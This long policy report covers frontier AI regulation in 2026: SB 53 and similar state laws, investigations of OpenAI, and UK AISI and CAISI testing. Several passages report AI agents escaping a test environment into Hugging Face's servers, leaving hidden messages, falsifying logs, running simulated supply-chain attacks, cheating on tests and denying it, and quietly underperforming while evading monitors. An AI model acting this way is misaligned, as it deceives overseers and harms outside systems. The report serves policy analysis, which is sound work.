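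Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI says an investigation found the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details. Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

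The public record does not show who is right. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and a company can use such a rule to punish candour. In either case, other staff may become unsure what they are allowed to say to an evaluator. The safest course is then to say little, so the evaluator learns less. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

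Other companies' policies would not clearly prevent such a dispute. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither promise specifies which confidential material an employee may show an outside evaluator. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, who would depend less on what individual employees dared to share.

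### Fast revision and competitive pressure

Companies can revise a voluntary framework far faster than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. When readers noticed that the policy's definition of doubled progress had two possible meanings, Anthropic corrected the text in about five weeks. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary terms also let companies try different methods before a legislature settles on one.

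Competition might even strengthen voluntary safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He writes that rivals take much more interest in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible where recruits can see a practice and rivals can easily copy it.

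Holding back a finished model is expensive and hard for other companies to copy, and the record on this point supports the sceptics. The Seoul commitment to stop made no exception for competitors' actions. OpenAI adopted one in 2025, and Anthropic rebuilt its policy around the same concern in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, warns that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It still favours an honest statement of limits over a promise that the company would not keep. That view is reasonable, but it means accepting that the original promise would probably have failed under pressure.

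Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models, although no such promise required it to. Amodei announced the pause in an essay on 30 November 2026, saying it was meant to let safety and security measures keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause binds no other company, and Anthropic can end it at any time. In the same essay, Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

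## What state laws require before and after release

California's SB 53 makes developers' published safety frameworks legally binding and requires reports at release and after serious incidents. It has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same design and mostly apply from January 2027. None of the three laws lets a state approve a model before release or order a developer to hold one back. If a developer breaks the law, the state can seek a fine afterwards.

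### SB 53 as a compliance calendar

The table follows the enacted text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). "All" means every developer of a model above the act's compute threshold, and "large" means those developers with revenue above $500 million.

| When | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| At all times | Large | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| At least once a year | Large | Review the framework |
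| Within 30 days of a material change to the framework | Large | Publish the new text and the reason for the change |
| Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | All | Publish a transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Large | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
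| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | All | Report it to the state |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All | Tell the police or another suitable authority |
| Continuously by posted notice, or once a year in writing | All | Inform staff who handle these risks of their whistleblower rights |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The act does not set a minimum standard for any of them. It addresses only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in a company's share price. The model must also have contributed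 to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

Smaller developers must include only basic information in the transparency report, such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document companies already publish with most models, meets the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

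A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the act defines as making the model available to a third party for use. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count. On a natural reading, a developer can give a model to CAISI for evaluation without publishing a report, but must publish one for a limited release to trusted partners who use the model.

Internal use gets less scrutiny. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their own use of a model, but it sets no minimum for what an assessment involves. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law & AI, 2026) warns that such a reporting duty can encourage a company to assess less, or less rigorously. SB 53 partly offsets this incentive by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks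 how they assess internal risks, and to follow those descriptions.

All of these confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the office's online portal, which takes incident reports from developers and the public. An incident report only has to include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

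### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the act, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If the employee sues and proves that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

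SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore does not clearly protect the kind of contact at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals, although California's general whistleblower statute still applies.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For the smallest company that counts as large, one penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, though penalties for several violations could add up. The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

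The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report or conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than the version that will take effect. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she had negotiated made the bill similar to California's law. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

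New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the New York and Illinois laws also require large developers to file up-to-date ownership information with the state, but California's does not. The forum lists California and Illinois, but not New York, as states whose frontier laws protect whistleblowers.

The most important difference may be the power to write rules. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, gave it authority to write rules. If the first reports are useless, the office may be able to require better ones without waiting for the legislature. In California, SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal reporting rules that developers may follow in place of the state's, but not set its own requirements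 for what a report should contain.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois's SB 315 as the third enacted state law on frontier models. SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million maximum for repeat violations as New York's law. It also requires outside audits, which the other two states dropped, but it doesn't create a system for licensing auditors, so the quality of the audits will depend largely on whom developers hire.

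The California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in identical words, so New York and Illinois will not receive reports of more incidents than California does, though they will receive them sooner.

### What outsiders can see of the first year

The public cannot tell how many reports companies have filed with Cal OES. The act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports.

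Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said at a hearing on 10 August that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The published documents are easier to check, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of falling short of them. The first complaint, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had reached the "high" level of hacking risk in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. Fortune (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. The second complaint, in September, concerned the Astra models. In *OpenAI may have violated California's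 AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control.

These are a watchdog's allegations, not findings by the state, but they show that SB 53 gives outsiders something to measure a company against. The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had written down fairly specific promises. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse, and one weakness of SB 53 is that it does little to stop a developer from making the next version of its framework vaguer.

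### The incidents of summer 2026

SB 53's reporting duty was first seriously tested in July, when OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested had broken out of their test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and none of the incidents triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier break-in at a German website, which the company had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that break-in either.

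California officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". The agency's spokesperson added that the law is not meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company.

The definition explains why. A critical safety incident is any one of these:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
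- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined the clause's conditions in July and thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, although the agents could also be described as using every available means to finish a task. The condition about testing was arguably met too, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition about risk was the hardest, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences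 of misuse, and this incident was a long way from mass injury.

Their analysis and Snow's testimony both came before METR reported in late August that agents had left hidden messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs. Those findings make the deception much harder to dispute. The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger in September than when Cal OES dismissed it, although it is still unsettled whether the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

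Arnold and Llerena also consider the reporting requirement circular, because it applies only once a model has been deceptive or the danger has grown, and a developer often needs to investigate to know whether either has happened. They would require reports of incidents that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or expose a security failure.

A wider definition alone would not be enough, because SB 53 requires only a short report. Most of what the public knows came from OpenAI's own account and from METR, which worked within limits the company had set. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A state that wanted those answers would need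 the power to demand records, which SB 53's reporting provisions do not grant.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. He was running for Congress when he made the argument. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, though an audit might well have missed the flaw that let the agents out. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that auditors would by then have had a legal right to ask what OpenAI knew in May.

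### Investigations under older laws

State prosecutors have pursued OpenAI by other routes. In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and he served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old doctrine that is not specific to AI. A court that finds a nuisance can order whoever caused it to end it, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

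Alabama, which is not one of the three states with a frontier law, also subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* found that the subpoena relied only on the state's deceptive trade practices statute. Its sixteen requests cover other intrusions by OpenAI's models and the names of staff who raised safety concerns. Alabama has demanded far more through a consumer-protection law than California would have received from an SB 53 incident report. But a subpoena comes after the event, and OpenAI may contest it, so it cannot replace routine reporting.

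### California's plans to strengthen the act

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. By that standard, the law's results over the summer were disappointing, because the evidence reached the state through a company's voluntary announcement. The evidence still persuaded several people to change position. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California to toughen SB 53.

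Governor Newsom's administration published proposals on 18 November under which the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, widen incident reporting and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design successor models. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

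The proposals need legislation, and in early December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 people to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like those that occurred in the summer and give a state agency emergency shutdown power. If the bill passed in that form, California could shut down a frontier model for the first time, but it still would not approve models before release.

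### The federal effort to displace state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order's stated aim was to spare companies "50 discordant State" standards, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Justice Department's task force has to persuade a court to block it, for instance by arguing that the law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. The conflict argument is weak against SB 53 while Congress has passed no frontier safety statute. SB 53's own terms also exclude cases where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

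A federal agency might instead try to displace state laws by regulation, a possibility the Federal Communications Commission raised in September 2025. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in a joint letter (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The commission would have to show that Congress gave it this power, but its governing statute concerns communications.

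Congress could settle whether states can regulate AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Federal drafts have since included narrower preemption clauses.

The campaign has not overturned the frontier laws so far. SB 53 remained in force in November 2026, and New York and Illinois completed their laws after Trump signed the order.

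There are arguments for a single federal rule besides cost. Arnold and Llerena, who want stronger reporting, accept that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks, and that a report held by a state agency may never reach the people who could act on it. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047, still argued after the Hugging Face incident that regulation belongs at the federal level. State officials answer that there is no federal law to defer to, and Newsom accuses Washington of leaving regulation to the companies.

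The complaint about inconsistent rules is weak against the three current frontier laws, because they share their main definitions and a developer can meet most of the duties with one framework and one system card. The complaint would be stronger if California adopted its shutdown power and its own safety standards while other states did not. A developer would then have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or offer different models in different states.

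## How government institutes test a model before release

In the United States, CAISI tests models for the government, and in Britain UK AISI, a directorate of the science ministry, does the same. None of the three US state laws provides for government testing. A developer that has agreed to testing gives the institute a new model, often with its safeguards switched off. The institute's staff set the model tasks and report their findings to the developer, which decides what to do next. They sometimes publish part of the results.

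### The agreement and the version supplied

The body that became CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

The terms of CAISI's agreements with developers are public only in outline. They provide for testing before and after release and for joint research with the developer, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can run tests in classified facilities, and staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. The announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no penalty for a developer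 that hands over a model late or withholds it. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, but only a handful of the results are public.

UK AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare new models with older ones.

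Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and UK AISI's main hacking tests also use models with their cyber safeguards off. A model that refuses to attack a network scores badly even if it is capable of doing so. Removing the safeguards lets testers measure the most the model could do for someone who got around them or stole its weights. The resulting score doesn't describe what an ordinary customer would get, and UK AISI warns of this when it reports its results.

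### What the testers look for

The most developed tests are for hacking. In a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests a single skill, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of computers in which the model must chain dozens of steps together, as a real intruder would. Other tests start from a known software flaw and measure how far the model gets towards a working attack.

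For chemical and biological weapons, testers mainly measure "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided. The most direct method is to compare novices who use the model with novices who use ordinary tools. This is slow and expensive, so testers also use question sets. CAISI and the company Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. They often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

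A correct answer on DualChem does not show that a novice could do the work in a laboratory. CAISI is working on that gap, and in November it released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment by 22 February.

In safeguard testing, which is separate from capability testing, testers leave the model's protections on and try to get harmful help from the model despite them. An institute needs both measurements because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to release than a weaker model with none.

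Tests for loss of control look at what a model does without being asked. After incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, UK AISI checked whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets during a hacking evaluation (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). AISI ran the test before the model's public release and asked the model only to complete the evaluation. Testers used Petri, a tool in which other language models simulate the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. They also turned off the filters that would normally block such activity.

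In some runs the model invented false identities and slipped harmful code into mock open-source software. It carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software the target relies on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did so less often. The comparison between models is more useful than the 29.2% figure, which depends on how the testers wrote the scenarios and would probably be lower with the filters on.

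### Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty. The institute averaged five runs for Mythos Preview and other recent models, allowing up to 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the harder ones. On expert challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

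The harder test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens for each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

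Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which is built around industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle the industrial part.

UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The test ranges were easier than most real targets because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. But its performance was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the testers did.

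In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on The Last Ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models. The table combines these results, with dashes for figures that the sources do not give.

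| Model | Full takeovers of The Last Ones | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Leading US models in the July comparison | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range for the true success rate, runs from about 11% to 60% for three successes in ten and from about 31% to 83% for six in ten. These ranges overlap considerably, so the results on The Last Ones alone cannot establish that the May version was better. The increase from zero to three completions on Cooling Tower strengthens the case. CAISI has tried to improve practice here through guidance in which NIST urges evaluators to state the statistical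 model behind their results.

### A harder range

By April, UK AISI expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the best models. It built several harder ones in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's public authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a network with stronger security controls. Its designers planted no route through it, so a model has to find one that they missed. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had also been through a security design review.

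Two OpenAI models have beaten the Zero Energy test. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, tested for comparison, failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls these results a rapid advance since April.

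Small samples matter much less here. By the same calculation as before, twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true rate above about 76%, and the older model's complete failure is evidence that the range was not simply easy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other reservations. A set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. UK AISI had said in April that it would move to ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to intruders, but Zero Energy, despite its stronger network, still has no defenders.

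The cost still matters despite those reservations. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

### What CAISI has published

CAISI's recent detailed evaluations compare Chinese models that were already available with American ones. The fullest from 2026 is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. CAISI measured the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved on nine benchmarks in five subjects.

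| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Translating programs between languages | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
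| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

To combine these results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam-setting called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

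p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales models' ability scores so that every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task where DeepSeek has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier.

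DeepSeek's own report had placed the model level with American models only two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests, because the model did worse on several that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a fault in its own set-up. This is a good argument for government testing, because a developer that chooses its own benchmarks can make its model look better than it is without falsifying anything.

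The institutes' assessment of Kimi K3 covered less because the way the model was hosted allowed them to run only a selection of their hacking tests. Moonshot released the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the institutes reported on 23 July. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

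The United States and Britain were also founding members of an international network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has no authority over releases. Cooperation let both institutes use the same range and token limit in the Kimi K3 assessment, so their figures are directly comparable.

### Who learns the results

Testers report their findings directly to the developer. NIST says CAISI's agreements are meant to share information and prompt "voluntary product improvements", so the findings are advisory.

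The public learns much less from CAISI than it used to, and very little about what it found in the latest American models. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI has still published work on its testing methods, such as the November draft on uplift.

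UK AISI publishes results on American models in enough detail for others to debate them. Publication also lets the British government warn the people most at risk. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### Time, money and staff

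A short test tends to understate a model's abilities because testers have less time to find the instructions and tools that help it perform best. Tests of Mythos Preview showed the same effect, with its performance improving steadily as it was given more tokens.

UK AISI's access has also become less certain. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the report to Politico, whose sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. If the American review lasted until launch day, the institute could not test the model before release.

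CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent leader since the summer. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money and attention.

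CAISI has partly made up for its small size with outside help. Scale AI supplied the researchers and expert reviewers for DualChem, other agencies lend evaluators through the TRAINS Taskforce, and CAISI has a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined. This help lets CAISI do more with its budget, but it still needs enough experts of its own to judge the outside firms' work.

### Models that cheat or hold back

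A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in use. A model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or hide what it can do, and testers who see only the score could not tell. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, including attempts to find weaknesses in AI systems, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this, according to Kovacs's *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (2026).

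Both findings show that a score can be wrong in either direction, since cheating raises it and holding back lowers it, though neither proves that the models had detected that they were being tested. Low scores deserve more suspicion, because testers can examine a successful attack step by step for cheating, but a failure may leave nothing to examine. An outside institute is also less likely than the developer to notice a model holding back, because the developer has seen far more of the model's ordinary work.

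Private benchmarks such as PortBench and DualChem stop models from learning the answers in advance, but not from recognising that they are being tested. UK AISI has concentrated on monitoring, which usually means that a second AI system reviews a model's actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. AISI also acknowledges an incident in its own testing in which an AI system did not behave as intended. Running the GPT-6 Astra test entirely in simulation was one way to avoid another such incident, though a model may also recognise a simulation as a test more easily.

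### Changes after the test

A developer can keep training a model after the institute has finished testing it. The two versions of Mythos Preview, tested about a month apart, show how quickly a result can go out of date. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

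If a model changes after testing, an institute can test it again. UK AISI retested Mythos Preview, and CAISI's agreements allow for assessment after release. In October, UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps between training and evaluation (Daws 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Retesting works only if the developer tells the institute that the model has changed and supplies the new version.

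### No power to stop a release

Neither institute can block a release, and the outline of CAISI's agreements does not require developers to wait for its results. CAISI can pass a bad result to agencies with more power, but it does not decide which models enter the federal review. That depends on the NSA's separate classified benchmark. UK AISI can publish its findings and work with the NCSC to help likely victims prepare. The two institutes reported on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, and they could not postpone it.

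## The American federal review before release, step by step

Alongside CAISI's unclassified tests, the federal government runs a second review only for models with exceptional hacking ability. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out this review in fewer than 400 words. The agencies put the working details in a separate framework, which they finished at the end of July and have kept secret.

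### What section 3 provides

The section first gave the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. They had to consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, which acts here through NIST, CAISI's parent body. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model.

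The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The order is slightly unclear about what this decision covers. Read strictly, it lets the director choose the threshold but does not assign anyone to compare a particular model with it. The usual reading, shared by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), is that the director also has the final word on designating models. NIST is not among those consulted at this stage.

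The next three steps are voluntary for developers, who "would be able to" take them under the wording in the Federal Register. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order does not make any of these steps a condition of another, so under its text a developer could ask for a ruling and then decline to give the government access.

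The order does not define "access". Either an account on a hosted model or a copy of the weights in a government facility would qualify, although the copy carries a far greater risk of theft. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and for limits on use and disclosure, but it leaves all the terms to the framework.

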